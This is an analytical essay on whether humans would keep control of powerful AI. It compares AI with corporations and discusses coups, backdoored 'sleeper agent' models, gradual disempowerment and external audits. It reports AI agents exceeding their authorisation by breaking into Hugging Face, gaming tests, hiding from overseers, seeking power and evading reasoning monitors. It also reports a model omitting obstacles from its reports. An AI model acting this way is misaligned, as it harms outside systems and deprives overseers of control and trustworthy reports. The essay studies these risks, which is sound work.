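The researcher Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, uses corporations to test the standard argument that AI could cause a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. Applied to corporations, the argument is that they pursue goals, and that it is hard to give them goals that match human welfare. A goal such as maximising revenue may be useful at first but harmful once a corporation has enough power. Corporations can also do far more than individuals, so they would take control of the future and it would go badly. Most people don't believe this conclusion. Grace infers that the standard argument is missing something, because it seems to prove too much.

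She still considers catastrophe from AI a reasonable concern, though she doesn't see why anyone would think it overwhelmingly likely. She suggests that corporations might be different because they consist of humans, who can rein them in somewhat, and because they may not be smart or coherent enough to take over. She thinks people who make the standard argument should state these reasons.

To get from corporations to reassurance about AI, one needs something like this:

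1. Corporations pursue goals of their own.
2. They outperform individual people.
3. Their goals diverge from human welfare.
4. They have not ended human control.

Therefore a powerful AI with goals of its own would probably not end human control either.

### Whether a corporation has goals

A company can stick to a plan for longer than any of its managers stay, which is a good reason to say that it has goals. But Stross himself counts several goals in each company, including its official purpose, profit, expansion and whatever the person in charge wants. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, the directors, staff and investors wanted different things, and OpenAI had no goal of its own apart from theirs.

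Grace describes a range of goal-seeking systems, from an ordinary thermostat to a system that would upgrade the house, pay for research and build a mining empire to keep one room at 68 degrees. Harmless-sounding goals become dangerous towards the mining-empire end, because a system has to search very widely before it finds the terrible ways of achieving them. Companies are somewhere in between. They search for opportunities but miss many, partly because, according to *The UFAI among us*, they are good at passing information down a hierarchy and poor at passing it up.

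An AI might not be any more single-minded than a company. Grace notes that employers often prefer workers who follow the rules to workers who advance the company in ways nobody foresaw, and customers may likewise prefer AI that follows the rules. But an organisation made of AIs could be more united than a company. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to a chapter of Bostrom's book on superintelligence, says one advantage of digital minds is that copies could share the same goals. Companies need bonuses, managers and auditors because their employees have different goals.

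### What a company gains by adding people

Companies outperform individuals at many things, and even small groups often do. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* reviews experiments going back to the 1920s. In one from 1932, groups of four solved reasoning problems much more often than individuals did, and members caught many of one another's mistakes. But in a 1952 experiment with puzzles like the game twenty questions, groups of four did no better than pairs.

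Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes three ways a mind could far exceed human minds. The table's definition of collective superintelligence follows the EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence*.

| Kind of superintelligence | What it means | Does a corporation have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Doing everything a human mind can do, but much faster | No, its people think at the usual speed |
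| Collective | Combining many smaller minds into a system that vastly outperforms any current one in many general fields | It combines many minds, but falls well short of this standard |
| Quality | Doing intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot do | No, it can only hire the cleverest humans |

AISafety.info gives examples of what corporations can and cannot do. A company can design every part of a smartphone or sell coffee in thousands of places at once, because it can split those jobs into pieces small enough for individual people. But ten thousand average physicists would probably have failed to invent general relativity, and a company could never write an operating system in a minute, however many programmers it hired. A very fast mind could meet that deadline. According to a passage from Bostrom in *From HLAI to Superintelligence*, a simulated brain running ten thousand times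 faster than a biological one could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon.

Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, says that hiring more people improves some of a company's abilities but not others. A company that hires specialists becomes competent at more things than any one person could be, and it gets through more work in a month if it can divide the work up. But it can't hurry a job whose steps have to happen in order, and it usually reacts more slowly than a person would. Miles compares a company to a disk sent through the post, which may carry an enormous amount of data but takes days to arrive. Software could have a company's capacity and also respond at once.

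A company also can't reliably think of things that none of its people could. Suppose it asks everyone for an idea and uses the best one, and that the quality of ideas follows a standard normal distribution. This is a bell curve with an average of 0, on which about two-thirds of ideas fall between -1 and 1. The table shows how good the best idea would be on average.

| Number of people suggesting an idea | Average quality of the best idea, in standard deviations |
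|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 100 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 |
| 1 million | 4.9 |
| 8 billion | 6.4 |

The first hundred people add 2.5 standard deviations, but the next 9,900 add only about 1.3. Doubling the advantage of the first hundred takes roughly two million people. For *n* people, the average advantage cannot exceed √(2 ln *n*) standard deviations, which grows very slowly.

Improving the thinker can raise the quality of the best idea further than adding more people can. An AI whose average idea was as good as the best of a million people's would start 4.9 standard deviations above the human average. If its ideas varied as much as a person's do, the best of a hundred independent attempts would average 7.4 standard deviations above it, which is beyond the best idea of everyone alive. This calculation doesn't show whether anyone can build such an AI.

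The model overestimates companies in some ways. It treats everyone's ideas as independent, but colleagues tend to have similar training and read the same reports. If half of the variance in the quality of ideas came from what colleagues have in common, a million people's advantage would fall from 4.9 to 3.4. The model also assumes that managers can recognise the best idea. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol with the help of a move that looked like a mistake to commentators. Miles thinks that a company playing Go would almost certainly have rejected that move if someone had suggested it.

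In other ways the model underestimates companies. People improve each other's ideas instead of submitting them once, and an idea that is only slightly better can be worth billions. Very good ideas may also be more common than a bell curve implies, in which case extra people would help more. The figures illustrate how returns can shrink as a group grows, but they don't measure the intelligence of any actual company.

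Another difference is that people can often see when a company is making a mistake. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* contrasts companies with chess programs, which play so well that an ordinary person who sees a surprising move should assume it is good. Nobody has that much confidence in companies. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* notes that a company's share price often falls after it does something stupid. A commenter at AI Impacts accepts that corporations are a poor guide to how dangerous a superintelligence could be, but suggests that we could still learn something from them about restraining powerful agents. That use of the comparison seems sensible, and it is more modest than the one premise 4 requires.

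Grace argues that humans are powerful mainly because they share and accumulate discoveries. A Stone Age genius might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while an average American today can order drinks from across the ocean. Even with the mathematician John von Neumann working on it, the Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years. By this reasoning, one AI slightly cleverer than any human would be much weaker than Microsoft.

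This is a good reason to doubt that such an AI could take over the world by itself. It is a weaker reason to doubt that many AIs could do so together, because developers can run many copies of a model at once. Grace guesses that AI systems would be better than people at taking in what humanity already knows and at coordinating with one another.

### Whether people have kept control of corporations

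Companies' goals diverge from human welfare. Stross's example is the car industry, which, together with the oil, road-building and insurance industries, keeps people driving even though road accidents kill about 1.25 million people a year. But people also find cars very useful, and Stross credits regulation with making them much safer. A company would soon fail if nobody wanted to buy from it or work for it, so its goals have to overlap with what at least some people want.

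An AI's goals could be closer to human welfare than a company's, or much further away. Grace is fairly hopeful, because programs that learn from photographs generate convincing faces and almost never leave out the nose. An AI that learns from human behaviour might pick up human values about as accurately. But she also describes an AI that pretends to share its trainers' goals until it is free to pursue its own, which could be almost anything. A company can't easily have goals that strange, because its staff would have to go along with them.

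Lent denies that people have kept control. In Common Dreams he writes that corporations have "literally taken over the world" and that 69 of the hundred largest economies are companies. But a company's size doesn't prove that it has control. Even a company that takes in more money than a government can't tax people or put them in prison, and Australia got Meta to remove children's accounts.

The East India Company is a better example for Lent's argument. It ruled much of India with its own army until the British government took over in 1858. Humans were in control the whole time, since the company's directors were human and Parliament could overrule them. But the people it ruled had lost control to a corporation, and they had no vote in Britain. So although corporations have not ended humanity's control, a great many people can still lose theirs.

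The record is also good evidence about AI only if the things that kept corporations under control would work on an AI too.

### Which checks would still work

Several checks on a corporation depend on the people inside it. The table compares a corporation with an AI acting on its own and with a corporation where AI does most of the work.

| Check on a corporation | For an AI acting on its own | For a corporation staffed mainly by AI |
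|---|---|---|
| Staff can refuse, leak or resign | Works only if the AI's training leads it to refuse | Depends on the few remaining staff and on how the AI was trained |
| It needs workers and customers | It still needs people to supply power, chips and repairs | It needs customers but few workers |
| It acts at human speed | Fails, except where the AI has to build or move things | Fails, except where a person must approve a decision |
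| Courts can fine it | Unclear, since the AI may own nothing | Works if people own the company |
| Courts can dissolve it | Works only if someone can find and delete every copy | Ends the company, but perhaps not the AI |

Employees have stopped some projects. In 2018 Google decided not to renew a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage after thousands of its staff protested. But employees are far from a perfect check. Volkswagen sold diesel cars for years with software that cheated emissions tests, and measurements by outside researchers led to its exposure.

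Employees who rarely report wrongdoing can still be a strong check on a company if there are enough of them. Suppose 200 people at a company know about a fraud, and each has a 1% chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, there is an 87% chance that at least one of them will. If the company replaces 190 of them with an AI that never reports anything, the chance falls to about 10%. Real employees don't decide independently, because they fear the same boss, so 87% is probably too high, but a company will still find it easier to keep ten people quiet than 200.

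The AI could also make the company more honest. If its developer trained it to report fraud, every copy would report it, and the company would be harder to corrupt than one with human staff. Copies of the same model would probably behave alike whether or not they were trained to report fraud, so the check on the company would depend on whoever trained the model and wrote its instructions, instead of on the consciences of 200 people.

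A strike can stop a company because the company can't operate without its workers. An AI workforce presumably wouldn't strike, but the company would still need people to buy its products. Its dependence on human customers could also weaken if it sold to other companies run by AI. In the Slate Star Codex post *Ascended Economy?*, Scott Alexander imagines an investment fund with no humans involved at any point, and eventually companies "controlled by nobody but themselves".

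Stross gives examples of regulators failing to keep up with companies whose staff were all human. The European Union's rule about cookies, the small files that websites use to recognise visitors, led to notices only in 2011, when websites already had other ways to track people. Uber had operated for eight years and spread around the world before Europe's highest court ruled that it was a taxi service. A company that used AI to redesign its business overnight would be even harder to regulate, unless the regulators used AI too.

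Fines work on companies because the people who own and run them want to keep their money. They would still work on a company with AI staff and human shareholders, at least if the shareholders could make the AI change its behaviour. Dissolving the company would be less final than it is now, because a copy of the AI on another computer could carry on as before. When a court closes an ordinary company, its staff lose access to the building and have to find other jobs. AI Impacts similarly points out that a fence can keep people in but may not keep software in, because software can leave the machine it runs on.

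Unlike a corporation, an AI on its own can't own property, sign contracts or sue anyone, and Grace argues that people may go on denying AIs such rights and treating them with suspicion. Corporations have had these rights for centuries, and an AI that ran one could in effect use them. The corporation would also no longer need many people who might refuse to do what it asked.

Premise 4 is therefore plausible for an AI that depends on people as much as companies do, and much less plausible for one that doesn't. But a company could move from the first case to the second by replacing one employee at a time, and each replacement would look like a small change. Delaware law would still require every director to be human, but the directors could comply and still approve whatever the AI recommended. If nobody under them understood the business any more, they might not know enough to do anything else.

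## AI as a tool of its owner and AI as an actor of its own

If AI replaced most of a company's staff, its directors might have more control than ever, because nobody below them could refuse an order. Alternatively, the AI might ignore their orders, or the directors might give only the orders it suggested. Any of these could happen in a government too. People tend to call all three "AI taking over", although in the first a person is firmly in charge. The evidence for the three also differs a great deal.

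### Seizing power without help

Rulers have always depended on other people to carry out their orders. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners detained Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow, but an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed after three days. In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. Lawmakers still got inside and voted to end martial law a few hours later, partly because many soldiers were slow to obey.

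Rulers have always needed soldiers and officials, and executives have needed staff, so a plan that disgusts enough of these people tends to fail. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this protection if it could do these people's jobs, because a small group could then go ahead without them.

Davidson and his co-authors think a leader or a small group might use AI to take power, and that three developments would make this easier. A leader could openly fill an organisation with AI that obeyed only him. Somebody could give an AI a loyalty that its users didn't know about. Or a few people at the company or agency that built the best AI could keep it to themselves, and so be far ahead of everyone else at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

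| Route | Who might try it | Whose refusal would no longer stop them |
|---|---|---|
| Take over the existing armed forces | A head of state, or someone who had hidden a loyalty in military AI | Soldiers and officers |
| Build new forces | A company or government with advanced AI and robot factories | Workers, engineers and recruits |
| Dismantle democracy from office | An elected leader | Civil servants, prosecutors and police |

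Hidden loyalties could spread much like the backdoor in Ken Thompson's rigged compiler. An AI that helped to train its successor could pass the loyalty on, and an inspector who read the training code might find nothing wrong. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when the year was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. The researchers had put it there themselves, so the experiment shows that a hidden instruction can survive safety training, but it is not evidence that anyone has planted one in a real product.

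Inspectors can sometimes find a model's hidden goal. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues gave four teams a model with a concealed objective. Three teams found it. The fourth team, which could talk to the model but not examine its weights or training data, did not. Governments that buy AI from a company often have similarly limited access.

One objection is that soldiers do physical work. Even a drone needs people to build, transport and repair it, and an AI that writes excellent plans can't guard a bridge. A robot army is therefore probably a long way off. But someone who already controls the police may need AI only to replace officials and analysts, which requires no robots.

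The plotters would also have to trust the AI. A president who replaced every disloyal general with software would have few people left who could check or stop it, so he might end up putting the AI in power instead of himself. That risk gives him a good reason to hesitate, but it shouldn't reassure the public much. The argument is also still a forecast, because it assumes AI that can do nearly all of these jobs, which nobody has yet.

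Davidson and his co-authors want developers to train their models to refuse to help with coups, including coups by the developers' own executives, and to let outsiders test the models for hidden loyalties. They want governments to buy military AI from several companies and to make sure it obeys the law rather than one official. A model could then refuse an illegal order, as the Soviet unit did in 1991. But after the D.C. Circuit's ruling on Anthropic, a developer is safest training such refusals into a military model when the government has asked for them, which a government planning a coup would not do.

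In all of these scenarios the AI is a tool and a powerful person would still be in control, so one could say they support premise 4. But an owner who didn't need employees would have a kind of control that no company has today. Mark Zuckerberg can outvote Meta's other shareholders, but he still needs tens of thousands of people to come to work.

### The attack on Hugging Face

AI can also act against its developer's instructions, and this has already happened. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit security flaws. It gave the work to tens of thousands of agents, which are copies of a model that can use software tools and work unattended. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and offline.

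About 1,200 of the agents instead exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had set up themselves, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). About 700 of those agents took part in breaking into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

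The agents were trying to pass their test, but many had been given impossible tasks by mistake. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. Agents had found a way to produce the required answers by cheating, but they believed the automatic scorer would also check their method. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack gained them nothing.

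Wijk and colleagues found that more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack quickly joined it. One agent had concluded that it should not harm real systems, but went ahead when another posted "GO". Some agents refused, including one that described the others' conduct in its reasoning as "clearly unethical" and left. A group of human employees would probably have disagreed more.

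The table shows how long it took people to find out.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent used a message board and reached the internet | An OpenAI team saw this, but the leaders who handled July's outage did not know about the board |
| 4–5 July | Heavy use by agents crashed a shared service | OpenAI's security team rebuilt the service, which also happened to wipe the board |
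| 8 July | Agents set up a new board after testing resumed | Apparently nothing |
| 10–13 July | Agents found login details for Hugging Face and broke into its systems | Hugging Face caught and contained the attack |
| 16 July | Agents were now trying to get further into OpenAI's own network | Hugging Face disclosed the attack without knowing who was responsible |
| 19–21 July | Agents gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's research computers | An alert led OpenAI to start stopping the tests, connect them to the attack and announce this |

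Hugging Face therefore announced the attack five days before OpenAI, whose models had carried it out, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* points out. OpenAI had a system that checks its models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but was not using it on these tests. The company says the system's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

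These accounts are fairly reliable, because OpenAI had a strong incentive to play down the incident. The outside investigators took no payment from the company and read transcripts that it had not edited. But they spent only six days there, and OpenAI could remove confidential information from what they published. They say that, except where noted, it removed nothing else that mattered to their conclusions.

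### How much control OpenAI lost

For at least eleven days, OpenAI did not decide what these agents did, which is the most basic part of control. But it still owned the computers and could stop the tests, and its staff did so once they understood what was happening. Until then, it lacked mainly the knowledge that it needed to step in.

The agents had no evident plan to keep any of the power they gained. By the morning of 12 July many of their runs had ended, including those of all the main coordinators the investigators identified, and activity against Hugging Face dropped. No ministry or bank took orders from them. To keep control of an institution, an AI would need to keep running, hide from or resist the people who wanted to stop it, and either get other people to cooperate or manage without them. The incident is good evidence that agents can hide from inattentive people for days, but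 little evidence of whether they can do the rest.

The agents' behavior does, however, support the worry that an AI may seek power even when its goal is trivial. Some of the agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting passwords and access that might be useful to the group. They sought power over other people's computers without being told to, because it seemed to help with a test.

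Dario Amodei draws a more alarming conclusion. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* quotes his September prediction that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He knows the technology, but he also runs one of OpenAI's main competitors, and the time he predicted has not yet come. Even then, the swarm would control computers rather than governments, though governments depend on computers.

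CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new security breaches* (2026) reported unauthorised actions during evaluations by Anthropic's Mythos 5 as well as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed*, a manager at a security company writes that Anthropic found three cases in which Claude got into real organisations' systems. He adds that in some of the incidents people had told the model it was in a simulation but left a route to the internet open. A model that attacks a real company because it mistakes it for part of a simulation has not clearly disobeyed anyone, so those cases look more like accidents with a dangerous machine.

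### A shelved model and a lawsuit

In late September OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to its most advanced model. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done. This is evidence that developers have control, because OpenAI found the fault before the model reached the public and cancelled a planned release. The company also briefly paused training of its most capable models and resumed only after cutting off their internet access.

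OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's safety report, which found that the new model behaved about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether it follows its developer's intentions, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading the system that reads its reasoning. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing this. But it relied on tests when it decided to shelve GPT-6.1, and a developer learns less from testing a model that can recognise the tests.

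Detecting misconduct does not always stop it. An agent in training escaped its restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot on 20 September, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, which summarises a complaint by California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. The complaint alleges that OpenAI detected this within minutes but that the training run continued for two more hours, until human reviewers intervened.

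Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. He says the company admitted to investigators that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but had told the public about only 27 of those incidents. Most were presumably much less serious than the attack on Hugging Face, and IBTimes UK warns that the figure does not mean 80 successful attacks. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. That figure needs even more caution, because it could include anything from a break-in to an agent opening the wrong web page.

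The lawsuit is partly a dispute about whose actions these were. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes Bonta rejecting "science fiction fantasies of rogue AI" and blaming a culture at OpenAI that puts growth before safety. In The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, an OpenAI spokesman replies that every major AI developer has met the same problem and that the company has published detailed reports on it. Both could be right, because the AI agents could have acted on their own and OpenAI could still be to blame.

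Courts can therefore hold a company responsible for what its AI does, though the penalties may be small. California is asking for up to $2,500 from each of two defendants for every violation. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the total would be up to $400,000, although a court could count violations differently, such as by the number of consumers misled. An order to test models safely would matter more. A court could also help the public find out what happened. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that AI companies have often disclosed such incidents weeks or months late, and sometimes only after independent researchers had discovered them.

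Outsiders can also find it hard to tell whether an AI is acting on its own or secretly following someone's instructions. The Vanguard USA reports that in October the AI company Cohere said a model from its Chinese competitor Alibaba had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a test. If the claim is true, the cause could be a fault, a deliberate instruction or something the model had picked up in training. People can also mistake ordinary computer failures for rogue AI. After a run of failures in November, the US homeland security secretary said that a contact of his suspected superintelligence. Investigators have instead traced the failures to a router installation, a software bug and a lack of network capacity.

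### Losing influence gradually

Jan Kulveit and his co-authors argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that humanity could lose control without any AI attacking anyone, and even without one dramatic advance in the technology. Economies, cultures and states have served people tolerably well, they think, largely because they could not run without them. AI could change this in each area:

1. In the economy, companies replace workers with AI because it is cheaper, and those that don't lose customers to those that do. People earn a smaller share of income, so companies have less reason to make what they want.
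2. In culture, AI produces more of what people read and watch, and more of the conversations they have. Ideas no longer need human minds to spread them, so ideas that are bad for people can spread more easily.
3. In the state, taxes come from AI companies instead of wages, and AI does the work of officials and police. A government that can manage without its citizens' work, taxes and obedience has less reason to listen to them.

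Each change makes the others harder to resist. Companies that no longer need workers can lobby for laws that suit them, and AI-made media can persuade voters that this is progress. Anyone who objected would struggle to find someone to blame, because each company and official would be responding sensibly to competition.

People could lose influence this way while getting richer. Suppose workers earn 60 of every 100 dollars in an economy. If the economy grew twentyfold but workers' share fell to 6%, they would earn 120 dollars out of 2,000. They could buy twice as much as before, but companies would be competing mostly for the other 1,880 dollars. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a worse version, in which people without jobs cannot afford to survive.

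Some of the mechanisms already have precedents. In a 2025 study, Budzyń and colleagues found that after Polish doctors began using AI to help find growths during colonoscopies, the share of examinations in which they found growths without it fell from about 28% to 22%. The study did not assign doctors at random, so other changes might explain the fall, but it suggests how people could lose the skill they would need to take a job back from AI. For the state, a rough parallel is governments that live on oil revenue instead of taxes. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil wealth tends to go with less democracy, though Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo later disputed this, and Norway is both rich in oil and democratic.

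The argument is weakest where it moves from workers to humanity as a whole. As long as the law lets only people own companies, the 1,880 dollars would belong to human owners. Those owners might be few and selfish, but humans would still control the economy, and the danger would be closer to the one Davidson and his co-authors describe. For everyone to lose control, the owners would also have to leave their decisions to AI. They might do so if owners who made their own decisions kept losing money to owners who let AI decide.

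*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises these scenarios for assuming that AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose their power. The criticism seems fair, because people who lose their jobs can still strike, riot or, for a while, elect someone who promises to shut data centres down. The scenarios are plausible only if people respond too late or too weakly, which is possible but needs separate evidence.

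### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think that people will remain in control. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed almost everything, but over decades. The paper treats inventing a method, building useful products and adopting those products as separate steps. Factories took about 40 years to benefit much from electricity because owners had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers. Hospitals can't reorganize every few months, even though AI companies can release better models that often.

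Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. "AI as Normal Technology" gives the example of a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in its developer's evaluation but missed two-thirds of cases when outside researchers checked it at a hospital. The paper concludes that tests such as exams measure progress in methods and reveal little about usefulness. Regulators, insurers and managers who have seen such failures will want evidence before they hand over a decision to AI.

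In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish what an AI can do from the power people give it. They argue that humans are powerful mostly because of their tools, and that AI will make people more powerful too. They expect more and more jobs to consist of telling AI what to do and checking that it has done it, using ordinary methods such as audits, alarms and limits on what each system can reach. They call superintelligence, as people usually imagine it, "incoherent". They recommend policies that build resilience, meaning society's ability to absorb failures and recover. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few trusted companies, because that would concentrate power and leave everyone exposed if one of them failed.

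Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi are similarly sceptical in *AI as Social Technology* (2026). They complain that people who write about human-level AI treat it less as a technology than as something that magically dissolves human institutions. Courts and ministries have survived the printing press and the telephone, and they tend to change a new technology as much as it changes them.

Narayanan and Kapoor clarified their claim in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, from September 2025. They found it strange that interest in their essay had risen after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people, because their view had never depended on how good the next model was. This makes their view harder to refute, but events could still contradict their prediction of slow adoption. Later that year they published a joint article, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, with researchers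 who expect superintelligence soon. The two sides agreed that a very capable general AI would not be a normal technology if it arrived and spread within a few years, and that AI should not be making important decisions or controlling critical systems.

The attack on Hugging Face weakens their view because it happened before anyone had adopted the technology. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release was mainly responsible, so caution by hospitals and regulators could not have helped. They could fairly reply that ordinary precautions would have helped. OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in the public version of ChatGPT could make its models over a hundred times less likely to break into computer systems in a similar test. But the company didn't use these precautions in this case, and no regulator required it to.

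Slow adoption also protects people less from gradual disempowerment than from a sudden takeover. Kulveit and his co-authors never said disempowerment would be quick. Their main disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor is over whether the people who supervise AI would keep supervising it properly. An official who approves 40 recommendations a day can check them, but if a competing ministry approves 4,000, her minister may ask her to stop reading them. AI companies may reach that point first, because they adopt their own products faster than anyone, and OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra is its first released model to reach the "High" level in its ratings for AI self-improvement.

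### A good ruler nobody can remove

Much of this worry assumes that an AI in control would have bad values, or none. Suppose instead that an AI with excellent values has governed an island for 50 years, and that nobody can switch it off or replace it. It runs the hospitals, courts and waterworks, consults the residents and explains its decisions. The residents are healthier and freer to live as they please than people anywhere else.

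Many people would move there. Philosophers who judge political systems by their results, such as Richard Arneson, do not object in principle to an unelected ruler if no alternative does better. A power to remove the AI would also have drawbacks. Residents might vote it out after a dishonest campaign and then mishandle an epidemic that it would have stopped.

Pettit would call the residents dominated, since they live well only because the AI lets them. David Estlund raises a different objection in *Democratic Authority* (2008). He accepts that some people know better than others how to govern, but thinks this doesn't entitle them to rule. His reply to the expert is "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor may know what a patient should eat, but that doesn't give him the right to lock her fridge. Most participants in the Global Dialogues seem to feel the same about AI.

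In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), John Stuart Mill asked what sort of human beings could develop under a perfect despot. He thought people with no part in public decisions stop thinking about them and come to care only about their private affairs. The islanders might be happy with that, but their grandchildren would inherit the arrangement without having chosen it. The grandchildren might also come to have better values than the AI's. A ruler with the best values of 1700 would probably have accepted slavery. Even if the AI could revise its values, nobody else could insist that it do so.

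The most practical objection is that the AI in the story is good by assumption, whereas real people would have to find out whether theirs was. Suppose a good AI is worth 100 to the islanders if they can't remove it and 95 if they can, because they might remove it by mistake. A bad AI is worth −1,000 if they can't remove it and −50 if they can. They would need to be about 99.5% sure the AI was good before giving up the power to remove it. These numbers are invented, but the threshold is high whenever a permanent bad ruler would be much worse than a mistaken removal. It is hard to see how anyone could be that sure about a model that can recognise when it is being tested.

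An AI with good values might be acceptable, then, if the islanders were really able to dismiss it. They could have a legal right to vote it out and still be stuck with it if none of them remembered how to run the waterworks.

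## Ways to divide control among companies, governments and the public

Much as with a bad ruler, people can get rid of the company behind a hospital's chatbot only if they can find out what it is doing, have the authority to stop it and can manage without it. Polls suggest that people want companies and governments to share control. Five arrangements would give part of that control to others: independent audits, public computing, open-weight models, international bodies and citizen input.

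### Independent audits

In an independent audit, outsiders examine a developer's records and systems and report what they find. The developer still controls its models but no longer decides alone what the public learns about them.

In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of the largest AI developers, which must hire an auditor every year from 2028, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version its first chamber passed, covers developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that use more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model. The auditor can read the unredacted versions of documents that the developer redacts for the public. The developer must publish the auditor's report within 30 days but can redact parts of it.

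The developer also chooses and pays the auditor. It can't make the payment depend on the results, and neither can have a financial interest in the other. But an auditor that hopes to be hired again next year still has a reason to be lenient.

The audit is also fairly narrow. Each developer writes its own safety plan, and the auditor checks whether the developer has followed it and met the law's other requirements. A developer that promised very little could pass easily. If a developer breaks the law, the state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

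California has chosen to regulate AI auditors. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) describes a law, passed in September, that will require auditors to join a public register before selling certain AI audits from 2029. The state can remove auditors who break its rules on independence. An earlier draft would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it, but the final version bars them from seeking or accepting one while they are working on the audit.

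### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic, and Sam Altman promised them "employee-like access" at OpenAI. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR had begun this work. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and about as much access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can criticise in public.

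OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four evaluators in November. The table compares the terms at Anthropic, as Reuters reported them, with those at OpenAI, as thezvi described them in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Evaluator | Company | What it examines | A limit on its work |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Cannot see customer data or model architecture |
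| SecureBio | Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Needs approval to publish |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developer | Lasts four months |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in one large training run | Narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own tests of its models | Cannot publish results about internal-only models |
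| Goodfire | OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

OpenAI's terms fall well short of what Altman promised. The evaluators can't read employees' Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI often approves the individual members of the research teams. OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators.

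Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that OpenAI agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the limits of its work. This matters because readers otherwise couldn't tell whether an evaluator found nothing wrong or wasn't allowed to look.

Employees may also be nervous about talking to evaluators. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October, two of whom believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI says they broke its rules on sensitive information.

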